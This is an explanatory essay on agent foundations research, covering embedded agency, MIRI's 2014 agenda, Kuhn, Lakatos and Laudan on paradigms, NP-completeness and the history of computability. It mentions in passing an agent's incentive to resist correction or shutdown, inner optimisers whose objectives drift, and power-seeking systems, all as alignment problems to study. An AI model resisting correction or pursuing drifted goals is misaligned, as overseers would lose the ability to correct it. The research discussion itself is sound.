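# Paradigm formation and cumulative progress in agent foundations research

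## What agent foundations studies and why its progress is disputed

Agent foundations is a branch of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals their makers would endorse. Its researchers try to define mathematically what an agent is and what it means for an agent to have goals and reason well. They hope to use these definitions to prove what a given kind of system will do and how to build it safely. Most of the work concerns idealised agents, models that leave out real limits such as finite computing power so that proofs become possible. Its methods are closer to those of theoretical computer science than to those of neural network engineering.

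Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the hoped-for theory of agents with two older achievements. Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about the motion of physical objects. The Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple abstract machine can carry out any procedure one can spell out step by step, let them answer questions about what computing can and cannot do. Nobody has yet produced the equivalent for agents. Following the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet share concepts, methods or standards of success. They disagree about whether the field is moving toward shared ones.

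### The standard model of an agent

In the textbook sense, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that fixes which action follows which observation. A utility function attaches a number to every outcome, higher for better ones. An expected utility maximiser picks the action whose outcomes have the highest utility on average, weighted by their probabilities. For an action a, an observation o and possible states of the world s:

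EU(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × U(a, s)

A delivery robot must choose each morning between a short bridge, which is sometimes closed, and a long road, which is always open. Crossing an open bridge has a utility of 10, arriving at a closed one 0, and taking the road 6. The robot can observe only a warning light. The bridge is open with probability 0.9 when the light is off and 0.3 when it is on. The expected utility of choosing the bridge is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the light off and 0.3 × 10 = 3 with it on, so the bridge is better than the road only when the light is off.

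Two observations and two actions allow four policies. If the light is off on 80% of mornings, taking the bridge when it is off and the road when it is on earns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 on average. Always taking the bridge earns 7.8, always taking the road earns 6, and taking the road when the light is off and the bridge when it is on earns 5.4. Anyone with these numbers can therefore work out what a utility-maximising robot will do without watching one, and researchers in agent foundations want this kind of knowledge.

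The example is easy because the designer, not the robot, listed the actions and states and filled in a payoff for each combination. The robot is not among the states. Much more ambitious models also leave the agent out of the world it reasons about. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence, maximises expected reward over every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist because, in its own model, it acts on the world from outside, with a policy that no event in the world can overwrite.

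### Agents inside their world

Real agents are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he interacts with only through a screen and a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can examine and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant think existing theory explains Alexei well but Emmy hardly at all, and they divide what is missing into four areas.

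Decision theory covers the choice itself. The formula above requires a value for every action, including those the agent will not take. Suppose the robot's program can work out its own output and assigns probability 1 to taking the bridge. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the road is then undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of taking the road, which is zero. In Demski and Garrabrant's main example, a program that reasons by searching for proofs about its own source code chooses a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar one.

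The second area, embedded world-models, concerns belief. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of complete hypotheses about its environment and discards or downgrades those that fit the evidence badly. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that the set includes the true hypothesis, but an agent smaller than its world cannot store even one complete and accurate description of it. The world can also react to the description. For example, if a mapmaker charts an unfinished road, the construction crew could read the map and deliberately build the road differently.

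An agent that learns, improves itself or builds other agents must entrust its goals to something more capable than it is now, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. The problem is also difficult for the more capable agent. For example, a very capable AI system trying to help a toddler would find that the toddler's wishes rest on a confused picture of the world and change depending on how the system asks about them.

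Subsystem alignment is the same worry applied to the parts of a single agent, which may have different goals from the whole. An agent that builds houses might start a sub-agent whose only goal is to build stairs. A mismatch can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough space of programs finds one that is itself an optimiser, with an objective that matches the original during the search but departs from it later.

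These areas overlap heavily. For instance, Bayesian updating is also theorists' main explanation of why an agent's actions on Tuesday do not conflict with its plans on Monday, so an agent too small to update in the Bayesian way has a delegation problem with its future self. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a concept of choice is wrong if it fails in a case as simple as choosing between two banknotes, and that developers of powerful systems would be badly placed if they had nothing better. They do not predict that future AI systems will get this choice wrong. They also do not require a solution to be a program anyone could run, which makes success harder to recognise, since a working prototype is neither necessary nor sufficient.

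### From one agenda to a wider field

The name "agent foundations" began as the label of a single research programme. In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, released a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". The agenda was later retitled to include "Agent Foundations", which distinguished the programme from a second one that MIRI was starting in parallel, according to a note added in July 2016 to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the second programme, which dealt with design principles for increasingly capable learning systems.

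Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, start from three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specifying goals that are beneficial, and ensuring that the agent lets its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make. They argue that testing alone cannot show whether a very capable system meets these challenges. As an example, they cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit produced a circuit that used the board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want an exact statement of the problem a system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why the practical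 system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but they think work on the problem statement can begin now.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their model for how this might go. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all continuations. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers can use the description to understand what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for computer chess. Much of their case depends on this analogy, which is open to an obvious doubt because agency lacks the complete rules and definition of winning that chess has.

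They chose six topics that looked open to immediate progress, that few others were working on, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. All six reappear in the later division into four areas.

| Topic in 2014 | Central question | Area in *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find in its model the things its goals refer to? | Embedded world-models |
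| Decision theory | What would have happened if a deterministic program had chosen an action that it does not choose? | Decision theory |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should a reasoner be in a consequence of its beliefs that it has had no time to work out? | Embedded world-models |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail? | Robust delegation |
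| Error tolerance | What would remove an agent's incentive to resist correction or shutdown? | Robust delegation |
| Value specification | How can a system learn what its operators intend from examples that leave much unsaid? | Robust delegation |

Subsystem alignment is the one area with no counterpart among the six. Demski and Garrabrant, whose full text first appeared online in November 2018, describe their work as largely a refactoring of the earlier agenda. Their biggest change was to the motive. Soares and Fallenstein had listed things worth understanding in order to align AI systems, whereas Demski and Garrabrant present a single puzzle about how agency works at all. They compare their kind of research to science and most other alignment research to engineering.

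The field has since expanded well beyond MIRI's list. *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong that runs to February 2026, covers work on causal definitions of agents and on statistical learning theory. It also includes infra-Bayesianism, an attempt to give learning guarantees for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world, and natural latents, a theory of which abstractions different observers would share. Some of this work addresses old questions. For example, a 2021 entry by Vanessa Kosoy offers a formal theory of "naturalized induction", the name Soares and Fallenstein had used for the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner.

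"Agent foundations" can now mean either the MIRI agenda and its immediate descendants, which centre on logic and decision theory, or more broadly any formal work on what agents are and how they behave. Altair distinguishes researchers who ask what an ideal agent should do, those who ask which systems count as agents, and those who look for designs that are safe or limited in principle. He counts his own work as agent foundations, although he leaves decision theory and game theory mostly to others. Tristan Trim (2025) remarks in *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* that the boundary is still unsettled. This affects how progress is judged, because theories of abstraction could be advancing even if proof-based decision theory has stalled, and a good theorem about learning does not vindicate the 2014 agenda.

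### The dispute in three questions

The comparisons with Newton and Turing assume that agency has a neat theory, but it may not. Altair keeps a list of cases that a good definition of optimisation should classify, including a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and human beings. One principle may run through them, or people may be using one word for several unlike things. Altair avoids studying the brain because he thinks useful results there are unlikely any time soon, for the same reasons that make nutrition a nearly impossible science. A sceptic of agent foundations could raise the same objection to studying agency.

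Even if a neat theory exists, people might not be able to find it without experiments. Altair argues for trying because humanity may get only one chance to build a powerful system safely, which would rule out the usual process of building prototypes and correcting them. He thinks that running experiments now would be a formality in his own work. His later post, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), compares the field with both disciplines. A scientist explains an observed phenomenon and tests the explanation on new observations, while a mathematician derives theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. He says agent foundations fits neither description. Its researchers want to prove theorems about real agents.

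Progress in agent foundations is hard to recognize. Altair's 2023 agenda said he expected even incremental results to take years, and one reader asked, "how would we know if we were making real progress?" Another reader defended the pace, arguing that too much pressure for quick feedback drives people towards problems that are merely easy to check, and that Einstein needed about ten years to turn an early puzzle about light into a theory. The comparison with Einstein is weak, because he could rely on a theory of electromagnetism that other people's experiments had already tested thoroughly, and agent foundations has nothing comparable.

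The questions in the table above have lasted, but that doesn't show that the results build on one another, since each generation of researchers could be starting afresh on the same list. The 2025 literature on embedded agents gives some evidence both ways. The most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to let it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, researchers have usually assumed that this fails, without proving it, and nobody seems to have analysed it in detail. That is a large gap in the basic model 25 years after Hutter proposed it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), however, does build on earlier work. It defines agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world, and bases that definition on a decision theory for sequences of choices that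 Everitt and colleagues worked out in 2015.

The field has not agreed on a standard for judging how much such examples count. In a dialogue about how paradigms form, Altair and Elizabeth discuss the problem that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, which makes it unclear what it would mean for the field to have a paradigm.

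## What a paradigm requires and how to tell whether research accumulates

Whether agent foundations could have a paradigm depends on what a paradigm is. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the word famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but he used it loosely, and one sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two uses. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share that explains why they understand one another and mostly agree in their judgments. He renamed this the disciplinary matrix. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a solved problem that members learn from and imitate. He renamed this an exemplar and treated exemplars as one component of the matrix.

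### What a scientific community shares

Kuhn describes four components of a paradigm. Symbolic generalisations are formulas, such as Newton's f = ma, that members of a field use without dispute and can manipulate mathematically. Many are partly laws and partly definitions. Ohm's law met strong opposition because accepting it meant changing what "current" and "resistance" meant, whereas the Joule–Lenz law, about the heat a current produces, used terms that physicists already understood. Researchers likewise use the expected utility formula both to work out what an ideal agent will choose and to define utility.

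Models are shared pictures of what things are or what they resemble, such as a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Members of a field need not all believe them. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists used the same rules for combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. Similarly, agent foundations could have a paradigm without settling what agents ultimately are.

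Values are standards for judging theories, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. Scientists can hold the same values and apply them differently. Einstein found an inconsistency in the old quantum theory unacceptable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to remove it. Kuhn thinks this variation is useful because science would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and there would be few or no revolutions if no one did.

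Kuhn considered exemplars the most novel and least understood part of his book. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. They learn to solve them by seeing each new problem as like one they have already solved, and researchers do the same. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a pendulum with all its weight at one point as a similar case. Huygens then analysed a real, extended pendulum by imagining it as many of Galileo's pendulums tied together, then suddenly released from one another. Daniel Bernoulli found the speed of a jet of water leaving a tank by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. All three solutions use the law "actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn calls the wording of the law virtually impotent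 by itself, because students have to learn from the examples what counts as a descent or an ascent.

While the matrix stays fixed, scientists do normal science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares to solving crosswords because the solver expects that an answer exists and that finding it depends mainly on skill. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and it is also the standard for judging proposed solutions, so solutions accumulate. Scientists ignore or explain away most results that do not fit, which Kuhn calls anomalies. A few are more serious, for example because they cast doubt on the theory behind a widely used instrument. A widespread loss of confidence is a crisis, and it usually precedes a revolution, in which the community revises the matrix.

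Revolutions preserve much, but not all, of the earlier work. Kuhn expects a new theory to keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems, but it may lose some of the old explanations, a loss philosophers call Kuhn-loss. Standards can change too. Descartes had explained the planets' motion by whirling matter that pushed them along. Newton's gravity acted at a distance with no mechanism, so many people in the seventeenth century thought it a poor account. Once physicists had accepted Newton's theory, they stopped objecting to theories on those grounds. When Coulomb proposed his law of electrical attraction, its resemblance to Newton's law even counted in its favour.

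### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

In Kuhn's original account, a young field has several competing schools with different theories and procedures. They spend so much effort arguing over fundamentals that even progress within a school is difficult. This stage ends when one school solves shared problems impressively enough to win over members of the others. Those who accept the solution also come to accept the theory, methods and language it uses.

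*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, follows this account. It adds that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for.

By 1969 Kuhn had dropped his view that a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm. He now thought that every school already shares the elements of a paradigm, and that a field matures when the kind of paradigm changes. A mature paradigm identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. On this later view, the problems and techniques that MIRI researchers share are not a sign of maturity, because every school shares some. To count as mature, the researchers would also need solved problems good enough for people with other starting points to copy.

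The field's small size doesn't prevent it from forming a paradigm. Kuhn thought that a typical specialist community might have a hundred members and that a revolution could take place in a group of fewer than twenty-five.

### Lakatos, Laudan and disagreements about progress

In the 1970s, the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan kept the idea of a large framework that guides research but did not require a single framework to dominate each field. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Lecture 14*, groups them together for this reason and prefers Laudan's version to Lakatos's, which is better known.

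Lakatos judged research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims surrounded by a changing belt of auxiliary assumptions. Newton's laws, for example, predict what an astronomer will see tonight only when combined with assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the heavenly bodies. If a planet strays from its predicted path, then under the programme's working rules, astronomers keep the laws and look for another body pulling on it.

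This could excuse any failure, so Lakatos added a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessors and rivals did not, and if some of these predictions come true. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. A programme is degenerating if its theories predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades despite an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. He also held that a degenerating programme can recover, so any verdict is provisional.

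Laudan measured progress by problems solved. *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes empirical problems, about the world, from conceptual problems, such as a contradiction within a theory. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a commentary on the book, stresses that both the number and the importance of problems count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) gives the measure as a subtraction, with every item weighted by importance:

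effectiveness = solved empirical problems − (anomalies + conceptual problems the theory generates)

An anomaly here is a problem that the theory fails to solve but a rival solves.

Suppose a field has three schools. Each proves new theorems every year from its own definitions, none uses another's, and none has predicted an observation. Kuhn would call the field immature, however good the theorems are, because no achievement has united the schools. Lakatos would accept the rivalry, but without new predictions he would have no grounds for calling any school progressive. Laudan would judge the schools by the problems their theorems had solved. He would give credit for removing a paradox, but in his formula this only cancels a deduction, so a theory that solved no empirical problem could never score above zero.

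If everyone in the field joined one school that kept solving familiar puzzles without predicting anything unexpected, Kuhn could consider this healthy normal science. Lakatos would call it degenerating, and Laudan would judge it by how much the puzzles mattered. So the claim that the field is making progress can be true on one account and false on another, even when nobody disputes the facts.

Laudan's measure appears to suit agent foundations best, but it needs a way to count problems. Using Newton's mechanics to find the orbit of Mars might count as solving one problem, or infinitely many, one for each moment at which someone could ask where Mars is. A theorem about every computable environment raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Alexander Bird has a deeper objection, that this kind of account can count false answers as progress. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed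 that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. By that standard, a scholar who deduced further false conclusions from a false theory behind that belief would be solving more problems. The danger remains in agent foundations even when results are proved, because a valid theorem about a badly chosen definition of agency may still give the wrong answer about agents.

### When theorems are certain but definitions are not

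Kuhn developed his account for the natural sciences, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as physics, astronomy, chemistry, biology and geology, but not mathematics. In the dialogue *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature* (Elizabeth, 2024), Altair suggests that branches of mathematics can also have a paradigm, if a paradigm is a set of methods that people agree solve problems. But scientists can also check their predictions directly against reality, for example by measuring how fast an apple falls, and he sees no equivalent way to check whether the definition of a concept is right.

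Altair expects agent foundations to get a paradigm when someone publishes a framework and readers recognise that it captures what they had meant all along. He thinks this happened with Turing's account of computation and Claude Shannon's of information. Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations had reduced anyone's confusion yet, and Altair said it had not.

Recognition by readers is a weak standard. Altair concedes that people can feel less confused while their beliefs make no sense. A critic in the discussion of *Many of our most foundational concepts have stemmed from first principles/philosophical/mathematical thinking* argues that researchers who can hardly imagine how an experiment would bear on their work can go on proving theorems forever without finding out that their theory does not fit the question.

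Elizabeth defines a paradigm more strictly, as a single solution to problems that people had thought were unrelated. Newton's physics explained both the falling apple and the orbiting moon. Plate tectonics explained mountains and the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, and geologists could use what they knew about one to make predictions about the other. Altair thinks this definition may describe how a field gets its first paradigm, since Kuhn wrote mostly about how one paradigm replaces another. Outsiders can also use it to test a framework, because if the framework unifies two problems, someone who has solved one should be able to make progress on the other.

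A concept can also be useful without making forecasts more exact. Altair had not yet studied chaos theory closely, but his impression was that it helps people recognize which systems they can expect to predict at all. Forecasters, for example, do not try to predict the weather a year ahead. A definition of agency might similarly help people decide whether it is worth trying to infer a goal for a given system.

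Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* gives the best account of how a field can improve its definitions without experiments. It follows the history of Euler's conjecture that, for every solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Cauchy offered a proof, but a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

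Mathematicians could have dropped the conjecture or declared that a hollow cube is not a proper solid. Lakatos instead recommends asking which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. If it breaks none of them, the proof relies on a hidden assumption that someone has to find. If it breaks one, mathematicians can make that step a condition of the theorem, which creates a new, sharper concept of the solids for which the proof works. But they can exclude too much this way. A cube with a square tunnel drilled through it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, so it satisfies the formula, yet a rule against all holes and tunnels would exclude it. This suggests looking for a more general relationship that covers every such solid.

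Mathematicians therefore have a reason to prefer one definition of a solid to another, even though no experiment bears on the choice. A good definition makes a proof work, covers the cases that matter and survives counterexamples its inventor had not considered. In a field like agent foundations, a paradigm would be a set of definitions that have held up in this way, and model proofs that show newcomers how to use them.

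### What complexity theorists take for granted

Complexity theory is a mathematical field with such a paradigm. It studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem as the input grows. A newcomer learns that the field sorts problems into classes by the resources they need and tries to show which classes really differ. Most papers have a familiar form, such as giving a faster algorithm, proving a lower bound (a limit that no algorithm can beat), or showing that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

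A reader who knows these forms can tell what a new result means without knowing who wrote it or which school the author belongs to. In alignment research, a reader often has to guess the purpose of new work from the author's name and a few keywords. Complexity theorists also have deep open problems, but they agree on what a solution would look like.

### Five checks on whether research accumulates

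Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan did not propose the following list, but their accounts suggest five working checks that apply to mathematical as well as empirical research:

1. A later proof uses an earlier theorem.
2. A new definition contains an older one, or someone proves the two equivalent.
3. People outside the group that introduced a concept use it.
4. A failure becomes a shared negative result that redirects other people's work.
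5. The result yields a prediction or a tool outside its own research line.

These checks differ in strength. A school can build on its own theorems for decades while everyone else ignores them. Use by outsiders is better evidence, but influence does not guarantee progress because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of citation counts, a publication may have moved a community in the wrong direction. A prediction or tool that works elsewhere is the hardest evidence to dismiss, because it has to succeed with people who have no stake in the theory.

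All five checks measure how far a line of research has come from its starting point, not how close it is to a particular goal. A line could therefore pass all five and still be no use for aligning AI. The encyclopedia's entry on progress draws this contrast with two travellers, one who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki and one who wants to reach San Francisco.

NP-completeness, a central concept of complexity theory, is an example of a clear pass. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. For example, the satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but a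 formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin independently found similar results in the Soviet Union.

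In 1972, soon after Cook published his theorem, Richard Karp used it to show that 21 problems from across combinatorics and scheduling are NP-complete. Cook had already shown that every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability, so Karp only had to translate satisfiability, or a problem already reached from it, into each new problem.

One of his targets was the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. The formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)" can be turned into a network with one point for each of its four options and a link between any two points that come from different brackets and do not contradict each other. A is linked to C, and B to both not-A and C, but A is not linked to not-A. Any linked pair gives a way to make the formula true. With k brackets, any k points that are all linked to one another do the same, so a fast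 method for finding cliques would also solve satisfiability quickly. Researchers have since proved thousands of problems NP-complete, usually by starting from a known one that resembles the new case, which is how Kuhn thought exemplars work.

Different definitions of the same concept have also mostly turned out to be equivalent. One definition of NP uses an imaginary machine that can guess, and another uses proofs that an ordinary program can check. They are equivalent because a record of the machine's correct guesses is itself a checkable proof. In 1992 complexity theorists proved a much more surprising equivalence, the PCP theorem, which defines NP using a checker that tosses a few coins and reads only a fixed number of bits of the proof. They used it to show that, for some problems, finding a roughly correct answer is as hard as finding an exact one. However, complexity theorists have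 not settled whether Cook's notion of translation, which allowed many questions to the target problem, gives the same complete problems as Karp's, which allowed only one.

The concept spread to other fields, where researchers used it to answer questions they already had. In 1982 Francisco Barahona showed that finding the lowest-energy state of certain disordered magnets is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that it is also NP-hard to determine who has won an election under a voting rule that Lewis Carroll devised.

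The clearest failure concerns whether P and NP are the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Researchers had early hopes of proving it by diagonalisation, a technique already used to show that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Diagonalisation arguments usually still work if every machine can consult an oracle, which instantly answers a fixed set of questions. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no argument that works with every oracle can settle the question. Many researchers turned to circuits instead, and in 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a comparable obstacle to a large family of circuit arguments. Anyone who claims a proof today has to explain how it avoids these obstacles.

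NP-completeness also gave people outside complexity theory a prediction and a tool. It predicts that programmers will not find a fast method that always works for any of these thousands of problems, and in more than fifty years they have not found one. Engineers use the translations in the other direction as a tool. To verify a chip design, they turn the question into a satisfiability problem and give it to a general-purpose solver. These solvers often handle formulas with millions of variables, which Cook's theorem gives no reason to expect, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Complexity theorists are still looking for a definition of difficulty that explains why the formulas engineers write are so much easier than the worst cases.

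## The case for finding the theory by mathematics first

Complexity theorists could begin their work because logicians had already settled, in the 1930s, what it means to compute something. The logicians did this before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Alex Altair thinks researchers could define agency in much the same way. His post of August 2025, *Agent Foundations: not really math, not really science*, makes a case that comes down to five steps:

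1. Agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. A theory of it can leave out neurons and transistors, as the theory of computation does.
2. Nobody can safely experiment on the agents that matter most. Powerful agents do not exist yet, Altair expects them to be fatally dangerous by default, and he thinks existing AI models do not show the phenomenon he wants to explain.
3. Researchers lack understanding, not data. They already know the mathematics of computation and the algorithms that train AI systems. They do not know what follows from them, such as how many of the resulting systems would seek power whatever their final goals.
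4. People have spent their lives among agents, which is enough experience to choose good definitions.
5. Researchers should therefore learn or invent the right mathematics, prove theorems with it, and use the theorems to help design safer systems.

The danger of experimenting is a reason to want such a theory but doesn't show that we should expect one, so the case depends mostly on the claim about data. Altair argues that nobody could have worked out chemistry just by thinking, because many different laws of physics would fit everyday observations. But people wrote AI's learning algorithms themselves, and he believes the answers about agents already follow from what people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. However, some conjectures have stayed open for centuries, and engineers who know a learning algorithm exactly still have to run it to find out what it learns.

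Altair's argument allows that people may need some experience of the world to understand agents. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered any of the theory of computation. Archimedes knew plenty of humans, who can compute anything given time and paper, but nothing in his life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. Altair thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have discovered the theory without first inventing transistors or magnetic memory. His case therefore depends on today's researchers being in a position like Babbage's rather than Archimedes', and he offers no way to test whether they are.

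Altair also means something fairly narrow when he says he needs no experiments. In replies to readers, he says he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes proofs as a way to understand how systems behave. This is a lower bar than building a provably safe AI system, which he is not trying to do.

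In one of these replies, Altair tells a critic that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This is in tension with the argument. If current models are not agents in the relevant sense, a theory of agency may predict little about them, and if they are, researchers can already experiment on them.

### How logicians agreed on what computing is

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of basic formal logic is valid. Someone who found such a procedure could show it to others, but proving that none exists required a definition that covered every possible procedure. Logicians produced three such definitions within a few years.

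Kurt Gödel, in lectures at Princeton in 1934, developed a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. He considered functions that a person can calculate from a list of equations by putting numbers in place of letters and replacing equals with equals. Two equations are enough for addition:

x + 0 = x
x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

To find 2 + 3, a person applies the second equation three times to get ((2 + 0) + 1 + 1) + 1, then uses the first to replace 2 + 0 with 2.

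Alonzo Church's lambda calculus contains only functions and a rule for applying them to one another. The number 3 is represented as an instruction to apply any given function three times. Adding 2 and 3 means applying the function three times and then twice more.

Alan Turing started by imagining a clerk working with pencil and squared paper. The clerk can take in only a few squares at a glance, tell apart only a limited number of symbols, and have only a limited number of states of mind. Turing's machine does what such a clerk does, one square at a time, on a paper tape. To add 2 and 3, it starts with two strokes, a blank square and three more strokes. It writes a stroke in the blank square and erases the last stroke, leaving five.

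These definitions have little in common on the surface. In 1936 Stephen Kleene proved that Church's and Gödel's pick out the same functions, and Turing proved the same of his own and Church's. Such proofs show how to translate each definition into the other. For example, a logician can code the state of a Turing machine (the marks on the tape, the machine's position and its internal state) as a single number. Each step of the machine then changes this number by a fixed arithmetical rule, so a list of equations can describe the entire run. Conversely, a machine can work through a list of equations, because substituting numbers for letters only takes copying and replacing symbols.

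The agreement was evidence because an arbitrary restriction in one definition would probably not have turned up in the others. Logicians had reason to worry about such restrictions, because an earlier, narrower class of functions had looked promising until Ackermann described a function outside it that anyone could compute, given enough time. Kleene tried to show by diagonalisation that Church's definition also left out a computable function. He planned to list all the functions it covers and define a new one that differs from the first function on input 1, from the second on input 2, and so on. He soon saw that no mechanical procedure could do this, because none can tell which definitions always produce an answer. He later recalled becoming a supporter of Church's proposal overnight.

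Gödel told Church that his proposal was thoroughly unsatisfactory. Turing's analysis of the clerk persuaded Gödel where agreement between definitions had not. The equivalence proofs showed that the definitions described the same class of functions, and Turing gave a reason to think it was the right class. No one can prove that it is, because the everyday idea of a procedure is informal, but in ninety years nobody has found a convincing counterexample. In 1946 Gödel singled out computability for not depending on the formalism used to define it.

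Altair presents Turing as someone who wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A reader objected that Turing wrote the 1936 paper to answer Hilbert's question, and someone who appears to be Altair replied that he had low confidence on the point. The reader is right, and this matters because Hilbert's question gave the logicians a test of their definitions that they had not invented themselves. Church and Turing both passed it in 1936 by proving that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. Agent foundations has no question as sharp. But Altair's argument needs only the weaker claim that the theory came before the machines and did not rest on experiments, which is true. As he points out, theorists also worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

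### What the same event would look like for agency

The closest equivalent would be for several people to define agency from different starting points, such as economics, biology and machine learning, and for someone to then prove that the definitions pick out the same systems. If agency comes in degrees, the proof might instead show that several measures rank systems in the same order. Researchers would still need a counterpart to Turing's clerk, an account of real agents that gives people reason to believe the definitions leave out nothing important.

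They would also need a question to settle. *The Plan*, which John Wentworth published in 2021 and has updated almost every year since, lists some candidates. Is an *E. coli* bacterium an agent, and if so, does it have a model of the world? Does a trained neural network contain smaller agents, and what do they want? These are less precise than Hilbert's question, because people could disagree about whether an answer is correct.

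Wentworth hopes for a somewhat different kind of theorem. The 2023 version of *The Plan* describes a "grand theorem" about systems under selection pressure, such as evolving organisms and neural networks in training. It would show that certain structures inside these systems come to match natural abstractions, the concepts that many different minds would form in the same environment. These concepts would not depend on which mind forms them, much as the concept Gödel valued did not depend on the formalism. Researchers could use the theorem to identify which parts of a neural network to treat as its concepts and what those concepts refer to. It would not define agency by itself, and Wentworth leaves questions such as how agents copy themselves until after it.

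His example of a concept that mathematicians have already got right is mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about another. Suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio. They could make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the internal signal, but this is not enough. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal Y be X². The correlation is zero, because the positive and negative values cancel. Yet anyone who picks up Y = 0 knows that X is 0. Mutual information detects the leak:

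I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ≈ 0.92 bits

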